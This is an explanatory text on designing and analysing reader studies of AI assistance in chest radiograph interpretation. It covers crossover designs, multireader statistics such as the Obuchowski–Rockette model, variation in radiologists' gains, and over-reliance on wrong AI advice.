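Having separate groups of radiologists read with and without the AI eliminates memory and carry-over effects, but it mixes differences in skill between the groups with the effect of the AI. These differences are large. The best and worst of the three radiologists whom Lotfinia and colleagues tested on their harder set were more than 20 points apart. With three readers in each group, differences that large would hide a five-point gain from the AI. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average, but any two groups can still differ considerably unless they contain many readers. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports a prospective study that randomly assigned 20 radiologists, which is a large number for this field but still a small sample.

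An alternative design requires fewer readings. One group of radiologists reads half the images with AI and the other half without it, and a second group does the reverse. Every image is then read both with and without AI, but no radiologist sees the same image twice.

*Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a competition without the swap, in which 111 radiologists read 50 radiographs without AI and then a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their reading time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds (about 66 to 39 seconds per image). The AI may have helped, but the second 50 images may also have been easier, or the radiologists may have got used to the task. The large number of readers doesn't help separate these explanations, because all 111 read the same images in the same order.

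A factorial study varies two things at once and tests every combination. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, combined AI advice with the clinical history, and they tried three assignment designs in parallel. Readings of all four combinations (neither, AI only, history only, both) let researchers ask whether the AI helps less once the radiologist knows why the patient came in:

interaction = (both − history only) − (AI only − neither).

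A study that varies both AI and clinical history can test whether the AI's effect depends on the history, which two separate studies could not do. But each combination gets only a quarter of the readings, and the interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is much harder to estimate than the AI's average effect.

### What crossover studies of chest radiographs have found

*Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) criticised earlier sequential studies and instead used a randomised crossover design with a washout period. Six observers, including thoracic radiologists, read 114 normal and 114 abnormal radiographs with and without a commercial AI tool. With the tool, their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.98, their per-image sensitivity from 80% to 89%, and their specificity from 89.3% to 96.6%. These gains are large, but the AI alone also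 had an AUC of 0.98, so readers could have matched that AUC by copying its output.

The gain was smaller in *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, another study of that period. Twelve physicians, some of them lung specialists rather than radiologists, read 230 radiographs twice with a four-week washout. Their AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with AI. The images were a random sample from 6,006 consecutive patients who had both a radiograph and a CT scan. The AI's AUC on that whole group was only 0.867, so it could improve the physicians' readings less.

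Ahn, Kalra and colleagues tested Lunit's Insight CXR 3 at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2021. As Morton (2022) reports in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, six radiologists, from residents to attendings, read 497 radiographs in one session with AI and one without. The AI's effect differed greatly among the four findings studied.

| Finding | Radiologists' sensitivity without AI | With AI | AI alone |
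|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 79.2% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Lung nodule | 56.7% | 62.9% | 82.5% |
| Pneumonia | 67.3% | 71.9% | 88.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% |

Specificity did not fall. The radiologists closed most of the gap between their performance and the AI's for pneumothorax, but only about a quarter of it for nodules. A pneumothorax is usually easy to confirm once someone points to it, whereas a possible nodule often remains doubtful, which may be why they rejected so much correct advice about nodules. Radiology Business reports that the AI's maker supported the study and that Ahn worked there. Independent replications would therefore be useful, though these ties don't explain why the results differed between findings.

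All three studies tested AI tools that are now several years old, but the newest comparable study found no improvement in accuracy. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, Lemke and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich had five radiologists read 1,861 radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. The sessions were 14 days apart, with the cases in randomised order.

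None of the four tools consistently improved accuracy. For pleural effusions and nodules, several combinations of radiologist and tool did worse than the radiologist alone because of extra false positives. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. Four felt more confident, which is a little worrying given that they were no more accurate.

The choice of cases may explain the contrast with 2021 better than the assignment or experience of readers. Half of the 2021 images were abnormal, while the Munich study used consecutive patients, so a larger share of the AI's flags in Munich were probably false alarms. Some of the false positives may have been real nodules, because the reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT findings where available, and the report could have missed them. EMJ's figures don't include how many. The assignment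 of readers can't easily explain the contrast, because both studies were crossovers with a washout. The Munich radiologists had only one to six years of experience, and less experienced readers usually gain more from AI, so experience can't easily explain it either, unless its effect ran opposite to the usual one.

### Randomising patients instead of readings

Researchers can also randomise patients instead of using a test set. Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023) did this at a screening centre in Seoul, in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* reports 10,476 participants. Radiologists read each participant's radiograph either with or without the AI, which the researchers had built into the ordinary viewing software. Radiologists detected more nodules that required action in the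 AI group, and the rate of false referrals didn't rise.

Each image gets only one reading that counts, so memory and second looks aren't a problem. Selective labels put sensitivity out of reach, because healthy-looking people don't get a CT scan, but the trial can do without it. The share of people in whom radiologists find a nodule is

detection rate = prevalence × sensitivity.

Randomisation makes the prevalence about equal in the two groups, so it cancels when we divide one detection rate by the other, leaving the ratio of the two sensitivities. If radiologists find twice as many real nodules with AI, their sensitivity is about twice as high with AI, even though neither sensitivity is known.

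This takes many patients. Suppose that 0.6% of the 5,000 people in each group have such a nodule, which is 30 people. If AI raises sensitivity from 50% to 70%, radiologists find 21 nodules instead of 15. That is a big improvement, but a difference of six people could easily be due to chance. A laboratory study with 100 diseased cases and a dozen readers would readily detect an improvement of this size.

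The trial was also open-label, so everyone knew which images came with AI. A radiologist who has AI for one patient but not the next may read the second image differently than she would in a department without AI. LungIMPACT, the trial of a triage tool, randomises whole days instead of individual patients.

### The laboratory effect

The radiologists in the Seoul trial were caring for patients, whereas those in a reader study know that someone will score them and that their mistakes will harm nobody. The *laboratory effect* is any change this causes in how they read. They may search harder than usual because they are being scored, or report doubtful spots more freely because a false alarm won't send anyone for an unnecessary scan.

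The results of Tomiyama and colleagues look like the second kind. Before they saw the AI's output, the readers reported a nodule, mass or consolidation in 41% to 45% of the patients who didn't have a visible one. If radiologists did this in daily practice, their department would presumably not have enough CT appointments for the follow-up scans. But the patients weren't typical either. All of them had a radiograph and a CT scan within two weeks, and some had other diseases that make the lungs harder to read, so the laboratory effect may explain only part of these false alarms.

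There is little direct evidence on whether radiologists read differently in a test than at work. *Radiologist Self-training* compared Australian radiologists' performance on mammogram test sets read at workshops or at their own clinics, and found no significant difference across 562 readings by 335 radiologists. The location apparently matters little, but both groups knew that they were taking a test. The mammography experiment on low prevalence compared real work with a laboratory set, but cancer was much rarer at work, so it can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of prevalence.

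Study tasks are also narrower than clinical reading. *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*, a study of brain scans, calls its own reading situation artificial because readers only had to look for aneurysms. Chest studies usually cover three to five findings. A reader who knows the list doesn't have to spend time on ribs or old scars, and knows that the AI is looking for the same findings. Ahn and colleagues tried to make their test more realistic by having readers fill in a template modelled on real reports and by choosing about as many images as a radiologist at the hospital reports in two full days.

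There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory effect changes aided and unaided reading by the same amount and so cancels out of the comparison. Radiologists who search unusually hard during a test overlook less, so the AI has fewer missed findings to catch and looks less useful than it would be at work. But they may also examine each of the AI's marks more patiently than they would at the end of a night shift, which makes it look more useful. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to study the same radiologists using the same tool in a test and at work, with disease equally common in both.

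## Statistics for many readers and many cases

When ten radiologists each read 200 radiographs, the 2,000 readings provide much less information than 2,000 independent observations would. If a nodule lies behind the heart, most of the ten will miss it, so one difficult patient accounts for all of those errors. Similarly, a radiologist who tends to overcall pneumonia will do so on many images. An analysis that treats the readings as independent therefore makes the AI's effect look more certain than it is.

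### Two samples in one study

A reader study samples both radiologists and patients, and both samples add random error to its results. Suppose, in an invented example, that a study collects 2,000 readings and 80% are correct. A single reading, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the readings were independent, their average would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(0.16 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points.

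Now suppose that 0.06 of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between cases and 0.002 from differences in skill between readers. The rest is noise in single readings. Then

variance of the average = 0.002/10 + 0.06/200 + 0.098/2,000 ≈ 0.00055,

and the standard error is 2.3 points. The 2,000 readings are worth about as much as 290 independent ones. Extra readers do nothing to reduce the part that comes from the cases, and extra cases do nothing to reduce the part that comes from the readers.

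If the same radiologists read the same images with and without AI, much of this variation cancels out of the comparison. The remaining variation is in the AI's effect, which may be larger for some radiologists or images than for others.

Statisticians call readers or cases *random* if they treat them as a sample from a wider population, and *fixed* if the conclusions apply only to those in the study. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) show how much this choice matters, using data from five radiologists who compared two kinds of MRI for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta. They calculate how many cases a new five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

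| Readers | Cases | What the result applies to | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Similar radiologists reading similar cases | 213 |
| Fixed | Random | These five radiologists reading similar cases | 126 |
| Random | Fixed | Similar radiologists reading these same cases | 166 |

A hospital that only wants to know whether a tool helps its own three radiologists can reasonably treat them as fixed. A regulator or a manufacturer usually can't, because the buyers' radiologists weren't in the study. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about the populations of readers and cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites this advice for its choice of 17 readers. Nine of them were residents, because the researchers expected residents to differ from each other more than senior radiologists do.

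Treating readers as random in the analysis doesn't make them representative. If a study recruits ten enthusiasts from one teaching hospital, its results apply to radiologists like them, however careful the statistics are.

Many ways of computing a standard error account for the sample of readers or the sample of cases, but not both. For example, *Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises an earlier method of averaging readers' performance because it resamples the cases but not the readers, which makes the standard error too small.

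### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Obuchowski and Rockette proposed one of the most widely used methods for such studies in 1995, and Hillis and others later improved it. The method first reduces each radiologist's readings to one AUC per condition, so ten radiologists who read with and without AI supply 20 AUCs. It then models these as

θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij.

- θ̂_ij is the estimated AUC of reader *j* in condition *i* (without or with AI).
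- μ is the overall average, and τ_i is the average effect of condition *i*.
- R_j is how much better or worse reader *j* is than the average reader in general.
- (τR)_ij is how far reader *j*'s response to the AI departs from the average response.
- ε_ij is error that comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency between readings.

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, whereas an ordinary analysis of variance assumes independent errors. The model therefore allows for three covariances. *Cov1* is between one reader's errors in the two conditions, *Cov2* is between two readers' errors in the same condition, and *Cov3* is between two readers' errors in different conditions. Researchers can estimate all three with the jackknife, by leaving out one case at a time, recomputing the AUCs, and measuring how they vary together.

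The test statistic is

F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + max(r(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)],

where *r* is the number of readers. *T* stands for "test", which in a study of AI means the condition, and *MS* stands for mean square. With *t* conditions, and a dot marking an average over readers or conditions,

MS(T) = r · Σ_i (θ̂_i· − θ̂_··)² / (t − 1),

MS(TR) = Σ_i Σ_j (θ̂_ij − θ̂_i· − θ̂_·j + θ̂_··)² / [(t − 1)(r − 1)].

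With two conditions, MS(T) is r/2 times the square of the average gain in AUC, and MS(TR) is half the variance of the readers' individual gains. MS(TR) therefore grows as radiologists differ more in their response to the AI.

The remaining term, r(Cov2 − Cov3), accounts for chance variation that readers share. Two readers' gains have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3) because they read the same cases and, in an AI study, see the same AI output. If the researchers happen to pick images on which the AI does unusually well, all ten readers will probably gain more than they would on other images. MS(TR) can still be small, because the readers' gains may be very similar to one another.

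The "max" is needed because an estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 can be negative by chance, although the model assumes that the true value cannot be. In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis (2023) simulated studies in which five readers compared two identical tests. The estimate was negative in just over half of them. Without the "max", the estimated variance of the difference between the tests was negative in 3% to 5% of the studies, which is impossible for a variance and leaves F undefined. A study of an AI tool that hardly changes anyone's reading comes close to comparing two identical tests.

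To get a p-value, researchers compare F with an F distribution that has t − 1 degrees of freedom for the numerator and

df₂ = [MS(TR) + max(r(Cov2 − Cov3), 0)]² / {MS(TR)² / [(t − 1)(r − 1)]}

for the denominator.

### A worked example

Suppose that ten readers have an average AUC of 0.80 without AI and 0.83 with it. Suppose also that MS(TR) = 0.0003 and Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.00003. All of these figures are invented. The overall average is 0.815, and each condition lies 0.015 from it, so

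MS(T) = 10 × (0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.0045.

The denominator is 0.0003 + 10 × 0.00003 = 0.0006, and F = 0.0045 / 0.0006 = 7.5. Without the case term, the denominator would be 0.0003 and F would be 15.

| | With the case term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| F | 7.5 | 15 |
| Denominator degrees of freedom | 36 | 9 |
| p-value | about 0.01 | about 0.004 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUC | 0.008 to 0.052 | 0.012 to 0.048 |

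The gain is significant with or without the case term, but leaving the term out overstates the evidence. If the effect were weaker, the omission could make an inconclusive study look successful. Without the case term, the analysis is the same as a paired t-test on the ten readers' AUCs. Hillis and Schartz explain that its conclusion is valid for other readers only if they read these same cases. That is too narrow for anyone buying an AI tool, because they would use it on new images.

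### When researchers use mixed-effects models instead

The Obuchowski–Rockette method works on one summary figure per reader and condition. It can handle sensitivity and specificity as well as AUC, but a sensitivity that rests on a reader's ten diseased cases is very rough. A mixed-effects model works on the single readings instead. For yes-or-no answers, it might be

log-odds that reader *j* is right on case *k* = β₀ + β₁·AI + u_j + v_k + AI·(w_j + z_k),

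where AI is 1 for an aided reading and 0 otherwise. The *u* and *v* terms stand for the reader's skill and the case's ease, and the *w* and *z* terms let the AI's effect differ between readers and between cases.

Mixed-effects models suit studies in which radiologists read different images or different numbers of them. They can also easily include other variables, such as whether the reader saw the clinical history. Some studies use both methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for AUC and mixed-effects models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

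Software will fit a mixed-effects model without *w* and *z*, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the AI helps equally across readers and images. The standard error of β₁ is then usually too small, for the same reason that F was too large in the example above.

### More readers or more cases

The formula for the squared standard error of the AI's average effect contains one part that shrinks with the number of readers and one that doesn't:

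SE² = 2·MS(TR)/r + 2(Cov2 − Cov3).

Extra readers reduce only the first part. Extra cases reduce the second part and also the first, because some of MS(TR) is noise from measuring each reader on a limited number of images. To work out what different changes to the study would achieve, suppose that in the worked example 0.0001 of MS(TR) reflects real differences in how much the readers benefit and 0.0002 is this noise.

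| Study | Standard error of the gain | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 readers, original cases | 0.0110 | 76% |
| 20 readers, original cases | 0.0095 | 88% |
| 10 readers, twice as many cases | 0.0084 | 93% |
| Unlimited readers, original cases | 0.0077 | 97% |
| 10 readers, unlimited cases | 0.0045 | over 99% |

Doubling the cases helps more here than doubling the readers, although both double the number of readings. But if the AI helped some radiologists far more than others, most of MS(TR) would reflect those real differences, and adding readers would help more. Extra cases are also expensive when each one needs a CT scan or an expert panel as its reference standard.

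Even a very large number of cases may not make up for having very few readers. In the MRI example, Hillis and Schartz calculate that eight readers would need 134 cases, six would need 170, and three would need more than 2,000. The Munich study of four commercial tools used many radiographs but only five radiologists, so it measured the effect on those five fairly precisely but is much weaker evidence about radiologists in general.

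Hillis and Schartz also compared using the same readers in both conditions with using different readers for each. Eight radiologists who each read 134 cases in both conditions give about the same power as two separate groups of ten who each read 135 cases. The separate groups need 20 radiologists instead of eight, and 2,700 readings instead of 2,144.

Researchers can also estimate power by simulation, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024), a checklist that accompanies a later paper on their data, describes the procedure. They drew readings at random from a pilot in which five radiologists did ten readings in each condition, and used them to build larger simulated experiments. They concluded they needed at least 4,000 readings to detect an improvement of 1.5 points in accuracy on one finding. Because they drew single readings rather than whole readers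 or whole cases, the simulation treated the readings as almost independent, so 4,000 was probably too low, though they collected far more than that.

A study with too little power is often inconclusive. In the MRI study, the AUCs differed by 0.044, with a p-value of 0.052 and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. Someone who saw only "not significant" might conclude that the two techniques are equally good, but the data are also compatible with a large difference.

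### How much individual radiologists gain

An average gain of 0.03 could mean that every radiologist gains 0.03, or that half gain 0.10 and half lose 0.04. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, looked for such differences among 140 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists had assessed 15 findings on radiographs from 324 patients, with and without the probabilities from CheXpert, the 2019 research model.

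Yu and colleagues measured *absolute error*, the distance between a radiologist's probability for a finding and the average probability from five expert radiologists, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the experts' average for a pleural effusion is 95 and a radiologist says 70, her error is 25. If she says 85 with the AI, her error falls to 10, an improvement of 15 points.

A radiologist's measured gain over a few dozen patients is partly luck, so the highest and lowest gains in a group of 140 will exaggerate the real differences. The researchers corrected for this with *empirical Bayes* estimates, which pull each radiologist's gain towards the group average. They first estimated how much true gains vary, by taking the variance of the measured gains and subtracting the average squared standard error. Then

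corrected gain = (s²·m + v·g) / (s² + v),

where *g* is the radiologist's measured gain, *s* its standard error, *m* the group average and *v* the estimated variance of true gains. With invented figures, if *m* is 0, *v* is 1 and *s*² is 2, a measured gain of 3 points shrinks to 1. The noisier the measurement, the further the estimate moves towards the average.

After this correction, the gains ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points across all findings, with the middle half of radiologists spread over 0.797 points. These numbers are small partly because most patients don't have most of the 15 findings, and radiologists who correctly give absent findings probabilities near zero have little to gain. Unaided errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points. For whether a radiograph was abnormal at all, gains ranged from −8.914 to 5.563 points.

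The half of the radiologists with the larger gains improved by 0.472 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.357. The overall average was therefore close to zero, although the AI apparently helped many radiologists and harmed many others. Some variance remained after Yu and colleagues subtracted the sampling error, which is evidence that radiologists really differ. They also report a very small p-value for the difference between the halves, but this is not evidence that radiologists differ, because the top half of any sorted list of numbers will differ significantly from the bottom half.

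### Experience doesn't predict who gains

A department would like to predict which of its radiologists will benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues tested three plausible predictors on the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey: years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, and familiarity with AI tools. The group was varied enough for a reasonable test. According to Nature Portfolio, experience ranged from one to 45 years, 35 radiologists specialised in the chest, and 73 had used AI tools before.

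The researchers fitted a model with all three predictors to half of the radiologists and used it to predict the gains of the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.070 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.091. Perfect knowledge of the gains would have separated the groups by 0.828 points. None of the three predicted the gains on its own. Familiarity with AI seemed to predict gains for one finding, fluid in the lung tissue (edema), but not after a correction for testing 15 findings. The predictors did no better for gains in AUC.

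Each group's average had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a modest relationship could still exist. The researchers also split experience at six years, which puts a radiologist with seven years of experience in the same group as one with 40. The result doesn't contradict the ChestView study, in which emergency physicians gained more, because Yu and colleagues compared only radiologists.

### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

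Many people expect AI to help the weakest radiologists most. Researchers often test this by comparing each reader's unaided score with her improvement, but this comparison will support the expectation even when it is false, because of *regression to the mean*. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, because part of their bad result was bad luck.

Suppose 100 equally skilled radiologists each read 50 cases without AI and 50 other cases of equal difficulty with an AI that has no effect. Each radiologist's true accuracy is 80%. By chance alone, their unaided scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Researchers then divide them into a "weak" and a "strong" half by unaided score.

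| | Unaided score | Score with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" half | 75.5% | 80% | +4.5 |
| "Strong" half | 84.5% | 80% | −4.5 |

The AI can seem to help weak readers and hurt strong ones even when it has no effect and all the readers are equally skilled. This happens because the analysis uses the unaided score both to measure skill and to calculate the gain.

We can put this more generally. Write *u* for a radiologist's true unaided error, *a* for her true aided error and *e* for the noise in the measured unaided error. If we regress the measured gain on the measured unaided error, the slope is

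[Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)].

If true gains are unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but Var(e) in the numerator still makes the slope positive. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance in measured errors, the slope is then 0.3.

Yu and colleagues remedy this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, which they call *split sampling*. In the invented example, the "weak" half would score 80% on a fresh set of unaided cases, and their apparent gain would disappear. Split sampling removes Var(e) from the numerator but leaves it in the denominator, where it pulls the slope towards zero, so the researchers corrected for that separately.

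When both measures came from the same readings, the slope in their data was 0.309 before any correction for noise in the denominator, and it was highly significant. It was no longer significant when the measures came from separate cases. Three of the 15 findings showed a relationship before correction for multiple tests, but none did afterward. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. Earlier claims that AI narrows the gap between radiologists therefore deserve suspicion if the researchers defined weak and strong readers by the same readings they used to calculate the gains.

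### Gains and losses follow the AI's errors

The size of the AI's error was a much better predictor than anything Yu and colleagues knew about the radiologists. They measured both the AI's and the radiologists' errors as the distance from the experts' average.

| AI's absolute error (points) | Average gain with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
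| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The last figure is based on only 371 assessments and could plausibly be between −24 and −9, but the trend is clear. Radiologists evidently couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

The direction of the error mattered too. When the AI's probability was too low by up to 60 points, radiologists still improved by 2.1 to 2.7 points on average. When it was too high by 20 to 40 points, they got worse by 2.9 points. Perhaps radiologists tend to give higher probabilities than the experts, so an AI probability that is too low can still move them closer to the experts' answer.

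However, the study did not assign the AI's errors at random. A model tends to go wrong on unusual or ambiguous images, and radiologists may respond differently to any advice on those images. Yu and colleagues warn against taking the figures to show how radiologists use the AI, and they suggest experiments with artificially set predictions. The trend also ran the other way for pneumonia and consolidation, and it was unclear when they measured performance by AUC.

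### Radiologists who know how good they are

A radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong should be better at deciding when to follow the AI. Martin (2026) tested this idea with the radiologists from the same experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. He and several co-authors had earlier found the effect in online workers who guessed people's ages from photographs.

Martin's *calibration* score compares a radiologist's confidence with her accuracy. If she gives a finding a probability of 90% or 10%, her confidence is 90%. Her answer counts as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Her score is minus the size of the gap between her average confidence and her average accuracy, so the best possible score is zero. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time scores −10 points whether her average confidence is 90% or 70%. To avoid regression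 to the mean, Martin measured accuracy and calibration on patients other than the one for whom he calculated the gain.

Among 227 radiologists, those with better calibration gained more from AI than others with the same unaided accuracy. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved their accuracy by 0.493 percentage points more on average (95% confidence interval 0.060 to 0.926, p = 0.026). Those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation higher improved by 0.685 points less.

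Better calibration predicted a larger gain only when radiologists were compared at equal accuracy. Calibration alone had no relationship with the gain (−0.009 points, p = 0.96). This would make sense if accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated, because their accuracy would leave them less to gain, their calibration would help them gain it, and the two effects would cancel. Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. A department therefore can't assume that its best-calibrated radiologists will benefit most, because many of them will be among those who need the AI least.

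The evidence is fairly fragile. Martin didn't preregister the analysis, and the effect was not significant among the 140 radiologists Yu and colleagues studied (0.337 points, with an interval from −0.232 to 0.905). It also lost significance with a more common measure of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the finding is present. A smaller analysis of 68 radiologists who read the same cases both ways gave a larger estimate for two broad findings, 1.86 points per standard deviation, but it isn't an independent replication because it uses data from the same experiment. All these results involve one AI model from 2019 that showed only probabilities, so they may not hold for newer tools that mark the suspicious area.

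Martin's finding about accuracy conflicts less with Yu and colleagues' results than it seems to. When calibration was left out of the statistical model, the relationship between unaided accuracy and the gain was half as large and just short of significance (p = 0.052). If less accurate radiologists do gain more, the difference is small.

Yu and colleagues suggest that, without reliable predictors, it may be necessary to measure each radiologist's response to the AI directly, but this would take many cases. If a radiologist is right 80% of the time and reads different cases with and without the AI, she would have to read about 2,800 cases each way for an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points in her accuracy. Reading the same cases both ways would reduce that number, but a department would still need far more test cases per radiologist than most reader studies contain.

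## Measuring reliance on right and wrong AI advice

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' gains shrank as the AI's errors grew, but wrong advice was more common on difficult images in their data. Researchers can separate the two effects by choosing which cases carry wrong advice. In this *planted-error design*, they might take a radiograph of a healthy chest and tell some radiologists that the AI found a nodule, tell others that it found nothing, and give the rest no advice. All the radiologists see the same image, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the advice.

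### Planting the errors

Ideally, researchers prepare right and wrong advice for every case and randomly assign one or the other to each reader. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues did this with eight chest radiographs in *Do as AI say* (2021). If every reader gets wrong advice on the same cases, as in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, those cases may be harder or easier than the rest, so a fair comparison requires unaided readings of them.

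Readers who know that the advice is false will look for mistakes, so these experiments usually need a cover story. Bernstein and colleagues told six radiologists that they were evaluating several AI programs, and explained the deception at the end. They excluded one radiologist who had suspected that the experimenter was interested in his or her behaviour, which left five in the results.

### Two rates and the unaided answer

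Over-reliance and under-reliance each have a natural rate:

over-reliance rate = right answers changed to wrong / all readings that started right and got wrong advice

under-reliance rate = wrong answers left uncorrected / all readings that started wrong and got right advice.

In an invented example, radiologists do 100 readings with wrong advice and 100 with right advice.

| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
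|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong before the advice | 30 | 30 |
| Changed after the advice | 21 from right to wrong | 18 from wrong to right |
| Right after the advice | 49 | 88 |
| Rate | Over-reliance: 21/70 = 30% | Under-reliance: 12/30 = 40% |

The table assumes that nobody changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

Researchers need the unaided answers to calculate either rate. After wrong advice, 51 answers are wrong, but 30 of them were already wrong. If researchers only compared right advice with wrong advice, they would see a gap of 39 points (88 against 49) but couldn't tell how much came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm. The same gap would appear if radiologists scored 49 unaided and only right advice changed their score, or if they scored 88 unaided and only wrong advice changed it.

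*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how large the difference can be with a real AI. Pathologists diagnosed lung disease with AI help in 5,264 readings, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120, so counting every match as over-reliance gives a rate of 78%. Only 12 of those 93 diagnoses had changed from right to wrong, because the other 81 were already wrong without AI help. That leaves at most 39 of the 120 readings that started right, so the over-reliance rate was at least 31% (12 of 39). The data given don't allow a more exact figure.

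Accuracy also fell in 20 other readings that did not meet the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Some people change their answer between two readings whatever the AI does. Researchers who compare readings from separate sessions should ideally have some cases read twice without AI, to measure how often answers change anyway.

### How often the AI can be wrong and still help

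In the invented example, 100 pieces of right advice add 18 right answers and 100 pieces of wrong advice remove 21. If *w* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, then

net gain per 100 readings = 18(1 − w) − 21w.

This is zero when w = 18/39, so the AI helps overall as long as fewer than about 46% of its outputs are wrong.

That limit sounds generous, but it depends heavily on how good the readers are to begin with. Write *p* for their unaided accuracy, *s* for the share of wrong answers that right advice corrects, and *t* for the over-reliance rate. Then

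break-even error rate = s(1 − p) / [s(1 − p) + t·p].

With *s* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.3 as before, raising *p* from 70% to 95% lowers the break-even rate from 46% to under 10%. Readers who are nearly always right make few mistakes for the AI to correct, so wrong advice has more chances to hurt their accuracy than right advice has to improve it. The formula assumes that readers are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad.

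*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports measured figures for a different radiography task. Between participants' answers before and after seeing the AI's output, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, which gives a break-even AI error rate of about 74%. Students gained almost as much from right advice (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong advice (9.6 points), so their break-even rate was about 58%. Some of these gains may come from looking at the image a second time.

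### Wrong advice about lung cancer

Half of the 90 patients in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues had lung cancer, confirmed by biopsy. The sham AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of each radiograph, and the experimenter read it aloud. In one AI session, radiologists believed that the results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another, that they would be deleted. In the third, they again believed that the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

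The table gives the error rates on the 12 cases with planted errors.

| Session | Cancers missed (4 cases, AI result "Normal") | Unnecessary follow-up (8 cases, AI result "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI result was kept and no box was shown, wrong advice raised both error rates by similar amounts, about 30 percentage points for missed cancers and 35 for unnecessary follow-up. But without AI, radiologists were right on 97.3% of the cancer images and only 48.6% of the healthy ones. If we assume that wrong advice never led a radiologist to correct an error, the over-reliance rate (the share of right answers that became wrong) was roughly 31% for the missed cancers (30.3 of 97.3) and 71% for the false alarms (34.6 of 48.6). The healthy images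 probably already looked suspicious, since radiologists wanted a CT for about half of them without AI.

The researchers write that they had to plant errors in cases that radiologists were likely to get right, and that this probably made the measured effects too small. This is plausible for the four cancers, which radiologists hardly ever missed without AI, but much less plausible for the false alarms.

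The unaided session always came first, but a drift towards recommending more CT scans can't explain the results, because it would have reduced the number of missed cancers, which instead rose in the session with AI. General fatigue or carelessness can't easily explain them either, because radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it on cases where the AI was right. So wrong advice very probably did mislead these radiologists, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

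### Advice from an AI or from a colleague

Radiologists might follow any confident advice, whether or not it comes from an AI. Gaube and colleagues tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest radiographs, each with a short history and written advice giving findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts had created all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

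Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as AI advice, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. They did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. A survey about trust in AI would therefore not have reliably predicted how these radiologists used it.

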